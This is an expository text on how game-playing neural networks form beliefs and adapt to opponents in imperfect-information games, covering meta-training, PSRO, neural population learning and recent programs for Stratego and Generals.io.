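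A player loses nothing by using the recurrent state mₜ in place of the full history if mₜ determines the expected reward of each action and the probability of each observation that might follow it. If two histories produce the same mₜ, any action has the same expected reward after both, and each possible next observation has the same probability. The next recurrent state depends only on mₜ, the action and the observation, so the same action and observation lead to the same next state after either history. The argument repeats until the end of the game, so every plan has the same expected return after both histories.

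When there is only one player, its belief about the hidden state meets this condition. With an opponent, the probabilities of the next observations also depend on the opponent's policy, so a memory that is good enough against one opponent may not be against another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player needs no memory against an opponent who always cooperates, but against the unforgiving opponent it has to remember whether it has already defected.

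### One unit for the peeking game

In the peeking game a single number is enough memory for the readings. Call it u. Start it at 0, add log 4 (about 1.386, using natural logarithms) for each reading of "rock", and subtract log 4 for each reading of "scissors". Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on rock by 4 or divides them by 4, and adding logarithms does the same thing. Against the coin-tosser, u is therefore exactly the logarithm of the odds on rock, and the probability of rock is

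b = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

One "rock" gives 0.8, two give 0.941, and one of each brings u back to 0.

The rest of the network has to turn u into an action. The best policy compares u with thresholds that depend on the number of peeks left, which player 1 can see.

| Peeks left | Show rock if u is below | Peek if u is between | Show paper if u is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.83 | −0.83 and 1.93 | 1.93 |
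| 1 | −0.34 | −0.34 and 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0 | 0.69 | (no peeks left) | 0.69 |

At the start u is 0, so player 1 peeks. After "scissors" u is −1.386 and player 1 shows rock. After "rock" u is 1.386, just inside the range where player 1 peeks again. This is the plan that earns 0.63.

If player 2 hides rock with some other known probability q, only the starting value of u changes, to log(q/(1 − q)). For q = 2/3 it is 0.69. One "rock" reading then raises u to 2.08 and one "scissors" reading lowers it to −0.69, so player 1 peeks once and shows the move that beats the reading.

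The same memory also works for the equilibrium policy, but f has to supply the 10/27 probability of a second peek after "rock", because that probability can't be derived from the value of u.

Suppose training produced a slightly wrong weight, such as 1.2 instead of 1.386. Two readings of "rock" would give a probability of 0.917 instead of 0.941, but every value of u would still fall in the same range of the table, so player 1 would make the same choices and earn the same 0.63. Against the coin-tosser, any weight between 0.35 and 1.61 gives this result. With a weight of 1.7, player 1 would show paper after a single "rock" and earn 0.60. Player 1 can therefore earn the best possible reward with a quite inaccurate belief, and training on reward alone would not correct that belief.

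### Why training on many tasks rewards Bayes-optimal play

A network can behave Bayes-optimally without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. Pedro Ortega and others argued this in 2019, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues restated and tested the argument in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020).

Before each training episode, draw a task from a fixed distribution and don't tell the network which one it is. The network plays the episode, and the training program adjusts its weights to raise the return. Over many episodes, the average return approaches

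Σ w(task) × J(π, task),

where w is the probability of drawing the task and J is the policy's expected return on it. A Bayes-optimal policy is by definition one that maximises this sum, with w as the prior. If training finds the maximum, the network is Bayes-optimal for the distribution of tasks on which it trained, however it does its calculations. Researchers call this kind of training meta-training, because the network learns how to learn within an episode.

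Suppose the task is to predict coin tosses, and each episode uses a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Episodes that begin with two heads come more often from coins that favour heads, and in exactly three quarters of them the next toss is also heads. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Predicting 3/4 minimises the average penalty in these episodes, and Bayes' rule gives the same probability.

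The same is true of opponents. If the network trains against the earlier even mix of rock-hiders and coin-tossers, its best policy is the plan that earned 0.655 under that prior.

The argument holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it, and either condition can fail. It also does not cover tasks outside the training distribution. For example, a network trained only against the coin-tosser would earn 0.46 against somebody who always hides rock, well below the 0.61 that equilibrium play guarantees.

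Even within the training distribution, one may not want a Bayes-optimal player. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, point out that such a player cares only about the average return, so it is indifferent between a certain 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1. In an unfamiliar situation, it acts as if it knew the odds. They altered both behaviours by changing the networks' training experience. For example, a network becomes willing to take risks if something in its training environment anticipates its plans and makes them more likely to succeed. To make a network react to unfamiliar situations, they showed it the advice of several models, which tend to disagree when a situation is new.

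### Translating one player's memory into another's

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks with known Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten, the player predicts the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin toss or a number drawn from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the player repeatedly pulls one of two levers with unknown average payouts and has to balance trying both against using the better one. Each episode lasted 20 steps. An optimal coin predictor only has to count heads and tails. If each lever either pays or doesn't, an optimal bandit player has to count each lever's successes and failures.

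They trained ten recurrent networks on each task. After training, the networks' predictions and bandit rewards were almost the same as the Bayes-optimal ones. In the examples they plotted, this was still true over 30 steps, ten more than in any training episode. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but later converged.

Two players can act alike but remember different things, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their memories, using the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if you can translate each state of the second into a state of the first so that the same inputs then produce matching states and outputs. If each machine can simulate the other, they do the same computation.

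Two players of the peeking game, Ann and Bob, make the same choices, but Ann remembers only u and Bob remembers his readings in order. We can translate Bob's memory into Ann's by adding up his readings. We can't translate Ann's into Bob's, because when her u is 0 after two peeks, his memory could be either "rock, scissors" or "scissors, rock".

With neural networks, the translation can only be approximate. Mikulik and colleagues fed the same inputs to a trained network and to the Bayes-optimal player and recorded the states of both. They then trained a small network on 500 episodes to translate one set of states into the other, and tested it on 500 new episodes. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when a machine continued from a translated state.

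The trained networks' states translated well into Bayes-optimal states, and the outputs agreed. When Bayes-optimal states were translated into network states, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks keep details that the optimal player discards, such as the order of heads and tails. Training does not reward a network for forgetting them.

They also found that on the bandit tasks the states of untrained networks translated about as well as those of trained ones. A large network with random weights maps almost every history to a different state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from the state. Decoding a belief from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and comparing the outputs is the stricter test.

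To see what happens when the optimal policy is unattainable, they also trained networks with no recurrent state, which saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows did much worse. A window as long as the episode almost closed the gap on some tasks but not on others.

### Learning to predict the next observation

Training a network to predict its next observation rewards accurate beliefs even where no decision depends on that accuracy. After one reading of "rock", the next reading will be "rock" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The unit with the weight of 1.2 would predict 0.66. It plays perfectly, but training it to correct this small prediction error would push the weight towards log 4.

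Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. Their recurrent network has 256 units and feeds a much narrower layer, the bottleneck. Two small networks use the bottleneck to predict the next observation and reward, and a third uses it to choose actions. They trained the recurrent part only to improve the predictions, with a small penalty for changing the summary more than necessary from one step to the next. They used the reward from playing to train only the part that chooses actions. For comparison, they trained a plain network of the same shape on reward alone.

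The ten tasks were of six kinds, all with computable Bayes-optimal solutions. Several were versions of the tiger problem in which reports were right 80% or 70% of the time. In some of these, the tiger also changed sides with probability 0.1 at every step, so old reports went out of date and a unit that only adds and subtracts could not compute the belief. With 80% accurate reports, for example, a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.74 before the next report, and a second matching report raises it to 0.92 instead of 0.94.

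Another task, the oracle bandit, has eleven levers and six steps. One of the first ten levers, chosen at random, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, never more than a wrong lever, but the amount identifies the lever that gives 5. As in the peeking game, the player has to give up something now to do better later. Before discounting, pulling the eleventh lever first and then the right one five times earns 25.55 on average, compared with 14.4 for trying the first ten levers until one gives 5 and then staying with it.

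Kuo and colleagues used the translation method on both kinds of network. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, in translating the exact belief into the network's bottleneck for some of the tasks. The error is high if the network's memory contains information that does not follow from the belief.

| Task | Trained on reward alone | Trained to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 |
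| Tiger, 80% reports | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Tiger, 70% reports | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Moving tiger, 80% reports | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Moving tiger, 70% reports | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 |
| Cart looking for a hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 |

The plain networks were sometimes better than the predictive ones. On the first tiger task, the error in translating the network's bottleneck into the exact belief was 0.08 for the plain network and 0.31 for the predictive one. Both errors are small, so the plain network did contain the belief, mixed with other things. In the predictive networks, the belief appeared only in the bottleneck. Their 256 recurrent units stayed far from the exact belief, and on the two-armed bandit they were further from it than the plain network's units (21.4 against 11.4).

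On most tasks both kinds of network earned close to the optimal return, so the differences in memory had little effect on return. The plain network fell short on the oracle bandit and on the moving tiger with 70% reports. On the oracle bandit it learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not use the answer consistently. The plain network could represent the Bayes-optimal policy, since the predictive network has the same layers, but training on reward alone did not find it.

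Kuo and colleagues also tested networks trained on the moving tiger with 70% accurate reports on the version with 80% accurate reports, without further training. The predictive network scored −15.9, close to the optimum, and the plain network scored −25.6. A player that only listened for 30 steps would score −15.7, so the gap may come from the plain network opening doors too soon rather than from the predictive network making better use of the reports.

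Removing the penalty for changing the summary made the predictive network much worse on the oracle bandit. Training the recurrent part on reward as well as prediction brought no general improvement. The extra prediction networks increased training time by 30 to 40%.

### Self-play without a fixed opponent

Meta-training needs a fixed distribution of opponents. In self-play, a network's opponent is a copy of itself that changes whenever the network does, so the 2019 argument, which requires a fixed prior, does not apply. The aim in self-play is usually equilibrium play.

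Ordinary self-play can cycle, as the two copies did in the CFR example. CFR deals with this by averaging the policies from all rounds, which is easy with a table but awkward with a neural network.

Another remedy is to stop the policies from becoming too sharp. In magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, each new policy is the one that maximises

expected value − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ).

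KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. ρ is a reference policy, often one that gives every action equal probability, and πₜ is the current policy. The α term pulls the policy towards randomness, and the η term keeps each step small.

The pull towards randomness moves the resting point, where the update changes nothing, slightly away from the equilibrium. In the contest without peeks and without the option of showing scissors, both players choose rock with probability 0.67 at equilibrium. With α = 0.5, the only resting point has player 1 showing rock with probability 0.69 and player 2 hiding it with probability 0.53. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.64. One can therefore start with a large α for stability and reduce it during training.

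PPO, the most widely used policy gradient method, similarly adds a bonus for randomness and limits the size of each step. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that such generic methods had a bad reputation in games with hidden information because nobody had tuned them properly. They compared PPO, a variant of it and magnetic mirror descent with four methods designed for games, including neural versions of CFR and other equilibrium algorithms.

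They used five games with 6 to 27 million information sets, consisting of a version of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. For each game and method, they tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs of ten million steps. They also wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly, which earlier work had mostly done only for much smaller games.

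None of the four specialised methods beat the generic ones. Two came close in some games, and the other two were mostly far behind. The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. These low defaults would explain why generic methods had looked so poor in earlier comparisons.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are much alike, that they tested only one method from each specialised family, some of which contain dozens, and that other settings or longer training might change the ranking. The result also concerns which method is best at training a network, and the networks were still some way from equilibrium. When they checked their code against earlier work, magnetic mirror descent left an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex, where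 a win is worth 1. A variant of CFR that stores a full table reached below 0.0005 on the first game and about 0.001 on the second.

The experiment does not test recurrent memory either. Every method used the same plain three-layer network, which carries no state between steps. The policy is a function of the player's information state, which is the player's complete sequence of observations and actions, so the network needs no memory.

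### Transformers and memories built by hand

A transformer is the main alternative to a recurrent network. It can store past observations unchanged and compute, at each step, how much weight to give each one. An observation from step 2 is therefore still available at step 10, even if its importance wasn't clear earlier. Storage and computation grow with the history, so in practice people limit how many past observations the transformer uses. A recurrent network does the same amount of computation at every step, but it can't recover information it has discarded.

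Two recent programs that beat the best human players use transformers that attend across the squares of a board, not across the history. People chose beforehand what information about the past the network would receive.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program cannot list a probability for each one, as DeepStack and ReBeL do for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Ataraxos learned by self-play, starting with strong randomness and large learning steps and reducing both over time. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the randomness too quickly gave fast early gains but left a policy that could hardly learn any more and was often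 easy to exploit. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four.

For each square, the network that chooses moves receives 455 numbers about the position and the past. They include which pieces have moved, where each piece started, what it has threatened or run away from, and where captured pieces fell. Twelve of them are probabilities for the type of the opponent's piece on that square, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved its pieces at random. The network also receives the last 32 moves and has no recurrent state.

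Sokota and colleagues tried recurrence and attention across time. Both made much better use of computing power in a separate network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, but not in the network that chooses moves, because they slowed training and used more memory. Sokota and colleagues expect both to help there too with a larger computing budget. I know of no cleaner comparison in these games, and this one does not show that either method is better than the other.

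The network that predicts hidden pieces is the closest thing in Ataraxos to a belief. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from it, plays each promising move forward from them, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did well. This search raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Search also helped with the crude probabilities that assume a random opponent, but the rating rose only to 2148, about 70 points lower than with the trained network, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

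Even the good belief describes how Ataraxos itself would have arranged and moved the pieces, not how Niemeijer would have. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so the result is good evidence that its policy is hard to exploit. It is not evidence of Bayes-optimal play against an unknown opponent, which would require learning about the opponent during the series.

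The second program plays Generals.io, an online war game on a grid. Each player sees only the squares near its own territory and tries to capture the opponent's hidden base, while a scoreboard shows each player's total army and land. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) models the game as a POSG and trains a transformer with PPO, rewarding only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, the program beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder.

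Here, too, the designers built most of the memory by hand. For each square, the network receives whether the player has ever seen it, the size of the last enemy army there and how long ago that was, and the changes in army size over the last seven steps. Two further inputs give the opponent's total army and land at each of the last 512 steps, which can show, for example, whether the opponent is expanding or saving up for an attack. The program beats the best human players even though these inputs contain less than a full record of the game.

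Straka and colleagues searched the network for something like a belief about the location of the opponent's base. Most of its 56 attention heads, which weight its inputs, had no clear meaning, but one seemed to track the base. At the start of a game, this head spread its weight over a band of squares at a plausible distance from the player's own base. After the players had met but before the opponent's base was visible, it gave the most weight to the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, and to that block or a neighbouring one on 79%. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%.

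This resembles the evidence from the bandit networks, except that nobody can calculate the exact belief in Generals.io for comparison. Straka and colleagues say their measurements do not establish what the head contributes to the policy. To find out, someone would have to change the head's weights during play and check whether the program starts attacking the wrong place.

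## 2017 to 2026: one network trained against a population of opponents

At best, meta-training makes a network Bayes-optimal against the opponents it meets in training, so the training needs a source of opponents. We can list them in the peeking game, where player 2 has only two plans, but nobody can list the sensible policies in advance for poker or a video game. Ordinary self-play supplies only one opponent at a time. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind built up a population of opponents during training. By 2022 they had trained a single network to respond to any mixture of such a population and to adapt as it identified its opponent.

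### Growing a population

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) presented policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random, and the method then repeats three steps.

1. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's current mixture.
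2. Play the new policies against all the others and enter the average returns in a payoff table, a normal-form game with one row or column for each policy.
3. Compute a new mixture for each player from the table.

Step 1 is a one-player problem because the opponents stay fixed while the new policy trains. Step 3 allows any rule for choosing the mixture. Putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, a method from the 1950s. Using the table's Nash equilibrium gives the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. In two-player zero-sum games, double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the whole game if the best responses are exact.

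We can run it by hand on the peeking game. Player 1 starts with "show rock" and player 2 with "hide scissors". Player 2's best reply to "show rock" is "hide rock", so from round 2 player 2 has both of its plans.

| Round | Player 2 hides rock with probability | Value of the small table | Player 1's best response | Which earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Show rock (already there) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Show paper | 1 |
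| 3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | Peek once, show what beats the reading | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5/12 | 0.58 | Peek, and peek again only after "rock" | 0.66 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 0.61 | Nothing better | 0.61 |

The loop stops with four of player 1's 147 plans, and the last small table has the same equilibrium as the full game. The algorithm does not always leave out so many plans. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors it must add every move before it finds the equilibrium.

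In larger games the new policies are neural networks and the best responses are only approximate. The table grows quickly, since K policies for each of n players need Kⁿ entries. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version with a fixed number of levels, which estimates the mixtures without storing the table.

They first used it to show how badly networks overfit to their training partners. In a laser-tag game on a small map, networks from different training runs scored 34% less together than networks that had trained together. On a map where the players saw less of each other, the loss was 72%. With ten levels of the parallel version, the losses fell to 5.5% and 15%.

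In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average of its own past policies. Fictitious self-play was less exploitable, but the population methods won more against a fixed set of weaker players. They suggest that fictitious self-play learns an accurate mixture at each decision, while PSRO mixes only once, over whole policies. They also suggest that PSRO's policies had learned to recognise a weak opponent's flaws during a hand.

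### What a mixture of policies cannot do

Each action in PSRO's table is a whole policy. A player who uses the mixture draws one policy before the episode and follows it to the end. That policy may react to its observations, as the plans with peeks do, but it learned those reactions by training against a single opponent mixture. The player also cannot switch policies when the evidence shows that the draw was a poor one.

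In the run above, player 1 never trained the plan "peek, show paper after 'rock', and peek again after 'scissors'", because it was never the best reply to player 2's mixture. Suppose player 1 now learns that player 2 hides rock with probability 0.8. That plan would earn 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the best plan in the population and 0.61 for the equilibrium mixture, which earns the same against every opponent.

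Those losses are small because the peeking game is small. Liu and colleagues describe a more general problem. A PSRO player has a best response ready only for mixtures that the solver proposed during training, even if the opponent uses the same population and announces its mixture in advance. Computing a new best response for each mixture is too slow when each one takes a long reinforcement learning run.

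### One network for the whole population

PSRO also has two practical problems. It usually trains each new policy from scratch, so every policy has to relearn how to move and aim. Someone also has to decide when to stop training each policy, and a policy that has stopped improving may have found a best response or may only be stuck.

*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) represents the whole population with one network. The network takes as input the observation history and a list σ of the probabilities of facing each member of the population. Different values of σ make the same network behave as different policies.

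A matrix holds the lists, one per row. Row 1 is empty and stands for a fixed starting policy. Each later row is the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table among the policies above it, following the same logic as PSRO. All the policies train at once, and the program updates the table and the rows as they improve. Two identical rows describe the same policy, so a new policy appears only when the one before it has become good enough to enter the equilibrium, and nobody has to decide when to stop training.

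The main test was running-with-scissors, a video-game version of rock-paper-scissors. Two players walk around a grid and pick up rock, paper and scissors. When one tags the other, or after 500 steps, they compare what they have collected under the usual rules. Each player sees only its own collection and a 4 × 4 patch of the grid in front of it, so it has to guess the opponent's collection from clues. For example, if rocks are missing, the opponent may be collecting them.

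The first three policies each collected mostly one item. In plain rock-paper-scissors, an equal mixture of three such policies is the equilibrium. Here a player can exploit that mixture, because the opponent commits to an item and then has to collect it in view. A player who reads the opponent's item correctly 60% of the time, and chooses at random otherwise, scores 0.6 per game on average. The fourth policy beat the mixture of the first three by watching its opponent and then countering it. The fifth learned to deceive the fourth.

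The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12, even when the designers allowed more. With eight policies, the single network beat PSRO populations of the same size, even when PSRO had twice as much training. Liu, Marris and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained new networks against a fixed equilibrium mixture of the first four or seven policies. A network with random starting weights never learned to beat this mixture, but one that inherited the population network's perception and memory layers did.

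### A best reply to every mixture

The population network still learns to reply only to the mixtures in its matrix. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, the source of the POSG tuple used since the first section, Liu and colleagues trained it on all other mixtures too.

1. With probability ε, draw a list σ from a Dirichlet distribution. Otherwise, pick one of the distinct rows of the matrix.
2. Draw one opponent from the population with the probabilities in σ.
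3. Play an episode. The network receives σ and its own observation history but is not told which opponent it is facing.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the return.

A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to lists of weights that sum to one, here with one weight per opponent. Its concentration parameter controls how even the weights are. At 1, all lists are equally likely. Below 1, a few opponents get most of the weight in a typical list, and well above 1, the weights are nearly equal. For three opponents, the possible lists fill a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one opponent. A simplex generalizes this triangle to any number of opponents.

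The list σ is an opponent prior, so this is meta-training with many priors at once. If training succeeds, one network contains the Bayes-optimal policy for every prior over the population. In the peeking game, σ would be the probability that player 2 hides rock and the probability that player 2 hides scissors. The network would have to learn all five best plans in the table, including the one that PSRO missed.

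The tests use the trained network in two ways. The informed policy receives the true σ from which the opponent was drawn. The uninformed policy always receives the uniform list, so it starts with all opponents equally likely and has to learn from play which one it faces.

### Five cards and hidden bids

The first test was goofspiel, a bidding game small enough for exact calculation. Each player holds bidding cards numbered 1 to 5. Point cards worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 come up in that order. For each, both players bid a card, and the higher bid wins the points. The players learn who won but never see each other's bids.

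The population held up to eight policies and started with one that bids at random. The second policy learned the known best reply to random bidding, which is to bid the card equal in value to the point card. The third, which we can call the sacrificer, learned the best reply to the second. It plays its 1 on the 5-point card and outbids the second policy by one on every other card, winning 10 points to 5.

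A player can compute the exact posterior over these opponents. An opponent can play its five cards in 5! = 120 orders, and the likelihood of the results so far under each policy is the total probability of the orders that agree with them. Suppose the random bidder, the matcher and the sacrificer are equally likely, and player 1 bids 3 on the first card and loses. The matcher bids 5 on this card, so it always wins. The random bidder starts with a 4 or 5 in 48 of the 120 orders, so it wins with probability 0.4. The sacrificer never wins. The posterior is therefore 5/7 for the matcher and 2/7 for the random bidder.

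To test whether the network tracks this posterior, Liu and colleagues added a readout head, a small extra network that takes the prior and the policy network's internal summary of the history and predicts the likely opponent. They trained the head alongside the policy but blocked its errors from changing the rest of the network. Before the first bid, the head's output matched the prior. After that, it stayed close to the exact posterior, and a head given a uniform prior soon matched a head given the true prior.

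This result is weaker than it looks, because the head receives the prior directly, which makes its task easy at the start. The goofspiel network also has no recurrent memory, since each observation contains the player's whole history. Mikulik and colleagues recovered bandit statistics even from untrained networks, and this experiment has no untrained network for comparison. The head's output shows that the summary contains the information about the opponent, but the returns are better evidence that the policy uses it.

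Liu and colleagues measured returns over 32 games against each of well over a hundred mixtures of the population, ranging from nearly all the weight on one opponent to nearly equal weight on all of them. The informed policy came close to the exact best response. The uninformed policy did noticeably worse, though the gap narrowed as the mixtures became more even. The Nash mixture did about as well as the uninformed policy.

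The prior matters so much in goofspiel because player 1 makes the first bid before seeing any evidence about the opponent. Suppose the opponent is either the matcher or the sacrificer, ties score nothing, and player 1 wants the largest lead in points. Whichever of these openings player 1 chooses, the first result reveals which opponent it faces, so it can play perfectly from then on.

| Player 1's first bid | Final lead against the matcher | Final lead against the sacrificer |
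|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |

Player 1 should open with the 1 if the probability that the other player is the sacrificer is below 1/6, and otherwise with the 2. A player who assumes even odds always opens with the 2. Against a population almost entirely of matchers, this player loses nearly a point per game and cannot recover it through later play.

### Time to look before choosing

The second test was running-with-scissors, again with eight policies. The network needed memory because a single 4 × 4 view shows almost nothing about the opponent, so Liu and colleagues used an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, with 512 units. They tested four ways of using the trained network against sampled mixtures of the eight policies: the informed policy, the uninformed policy, the Nash mixture, and a mixture that draws one of the eight at random.

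Both adaptive policies earned far more than both mixtures. The Nash mixture still won on average and did better than the random draw.

Part of this ranking follows from the design of the test. Liu and colleagues drew the mixtures symmetrically, so each opponent comes up equally often on average. Any policy that ignores the true mixture σ therefore earns, on average, what it earns against a uniform mixture, and the uninformed policy was trained to do as well as possible against that mixture. With perfect training, no other policy that ignores σ, including the Nash mixture, could beat it on average in either game. The experiments therefore measure the size of the gap, which was very small in goofspiel and large in running-with-scissors.

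The difference is how much a player has to give up to learn about its opponent. Every bid in goofspiel uses up a card, and the game ends after five bids. In running-with-scissors, a player can walk around and watch for a while before deciding what to collect. A player using a mixture doesn't use this time to learn, because its policy has already been chosen and may be the wrong one for this opponent.

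The Nash mixture cannot lose on average to any mixture of the eight policies. The uninformed policy has no such guarantee and could lose to an opponent chosen to mislead it, just as the fourth policy of the earlier population lost to the fifth. It is clearly better than the Nash mixture against opponents drawn evenly from the population, but these tests do not measure how much an opponent chosen to exploit it could win.

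### Opponents from outside the population

A real opponent will not have trained inside the player's own population, so Liu and colleagues trained a second population separately, from the same starting policy, and had the uninformed policy play against its members. Both populations learned to collect rock, paper and scissors, but their later policies were less alike.

The readout head has no output for an unseen opponent, so it can only spread its probabilities over the policies it was trained to identify. Early in an episode, it shifted probability towards the policies that behaved most like the unseen opponent. Later, in the few episodes that had not already ended with a tag, it struggled to identify opponents. Treating an unseen opponent as the most similar known policy is reasonable if the same response works against both. But among Johanson and colleagues' poker programs, a best response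 to one opponent often lost to another.

Sampling priors during training also affected how well the policy played against unseen opponents. Liu and colleagues varied ε, which sets how often priors are sampled from the simplex, and tested the uninformed policy against a uniform mixture of eight unseen opponents. The policy adapted poorly when no priors were sampled this way. It also did badly when all of them were, probably because the network then had too little practice against the mixtures that lead to new policies. Intermediate values worked best, and some also produced a stronger population. Each setting had only three runs, so the best value of ε is uncertain.

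The claim of Bayes-optimal play applies only to mixtures of the policies in the population, and only if training succeeds. In goofspiel, one can check whether training succeeded by comparing the network with an exact best response. In running-with-scissors nobody can compute an exact best response, so the informed policy's lead shows that it adapts well but not that it is optimal. Training took only about one day for goofspiel and three for running-with-scissors on a single accelerator. Eight policies are a small sample of the ways to play even these games.

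### Adapting during play, 2022 to 2026

Researchers still publish new versions of PSRO, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Much recent work instead studies how well one network can adapt to a ready-made set of opponents.

StratFormer, a poker transformer by Caen and colleagues, was trained against 50 opponents made by distorting an equilibrium policy so that some call too often and others raise or fold too often. It reads up to about 375 past hands and, for each decision, running totals of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, it plays the equilibrium policy and learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, it learns to copy the best response to the opponent it is facing, with a pull towards equilibrium that drops to zero for the weakest opponents.

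It earned more than equilibrium play against eight of the twelve new opponents. Its worst result was against one that calls slightly too often, where it earned 0.171 big blinds per hand less than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. A version trained without separate phases or any pull towards equilibrium gained about as much on average, but lost twice as much against an equilibrium player (0.101 compared with 0.050).

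Training a network to copy best responses is different from training it to be Bayes-optimal. In the peeking game, if the opponent is equally likely to be one who always hides rock or one who always hides scissors, the best responses to copy are "show paper" and "show rock". A network trained on these examples would show each half the time, earning 0.25 on average, and would never peek, because a player who knows the opponent never needs to. The Bayes-optimal plan peeks and earns 0.63. StratFormer can learn from whatever its opponents reveal, but its training gives it no reason to sacrifice reward for information.

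Training on reward provides that reason, but a network may still fail to learn to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) studied partners who have never met. In its simplest game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. A right guess scores 1, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can pass for 0. Bob then learns the number. The game lasts 16 rounds, and different Alices use different codes.

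An ideal Bob would pass the first time he saw a letter, remember what it meant, and guess whenever it came up again. If every code is equally likely and matches each number to its own letter, he loses only about three rounds and scores about 13 out of 16. But as the training pool of Alices grew, a single network trained against all of them moved towards one fixed policy that did moderately well with everybody. Ni and colleagues instead sort the partners into groups, train a specialist for each group, and pick a specialist during play by inferring what the partner intends. This method beat the single network in this game, and by more when the pool was larger. It also loses some of the intended benefit of simplex training, since a specialist suits a group and not a precise mixture of beliefs.

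An opponent can also manipulate an adaptive player by choosing its behaviour with the player's learning in mind. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a random policy defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The networks were not told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the moves so far.

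They first trained one network only against the simple opponents. It learned to identify each opponent within a game and switch to a best response. They then froze it and trained a second network against it, which learned to extort the first. Press and Dyson described such policies in 2012. Using the payoffs from the earlier example, suppose that player 2 defects just often enough that a player 1 who always cooperates earns 1.91 per round while player 2 earns 3.73. A player 1 who always defects would end up earning 1 per round. A player 1 that looks for its best response will therefore cooperate, even though it earns less than player 2.

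When Weis and colleagues let two extorting networks train against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Networks trained on the mixed pool from the start also came to cooperate, without these stages. Networks that were told whom they were facing, or that trained only against each other, ended up defecting. Each result comes from ten runs with different random seeds. The cooperative outcome depends on both players being able to gain from cooperation, which is possible because the prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who shapes what an adaptive player learns gains only what that player loses.

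Language models have broad knowledge of how people behave, but they do not reliably adapt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, bargain over a price 20 times in a row, with the full record visible to both. Their results were usually no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

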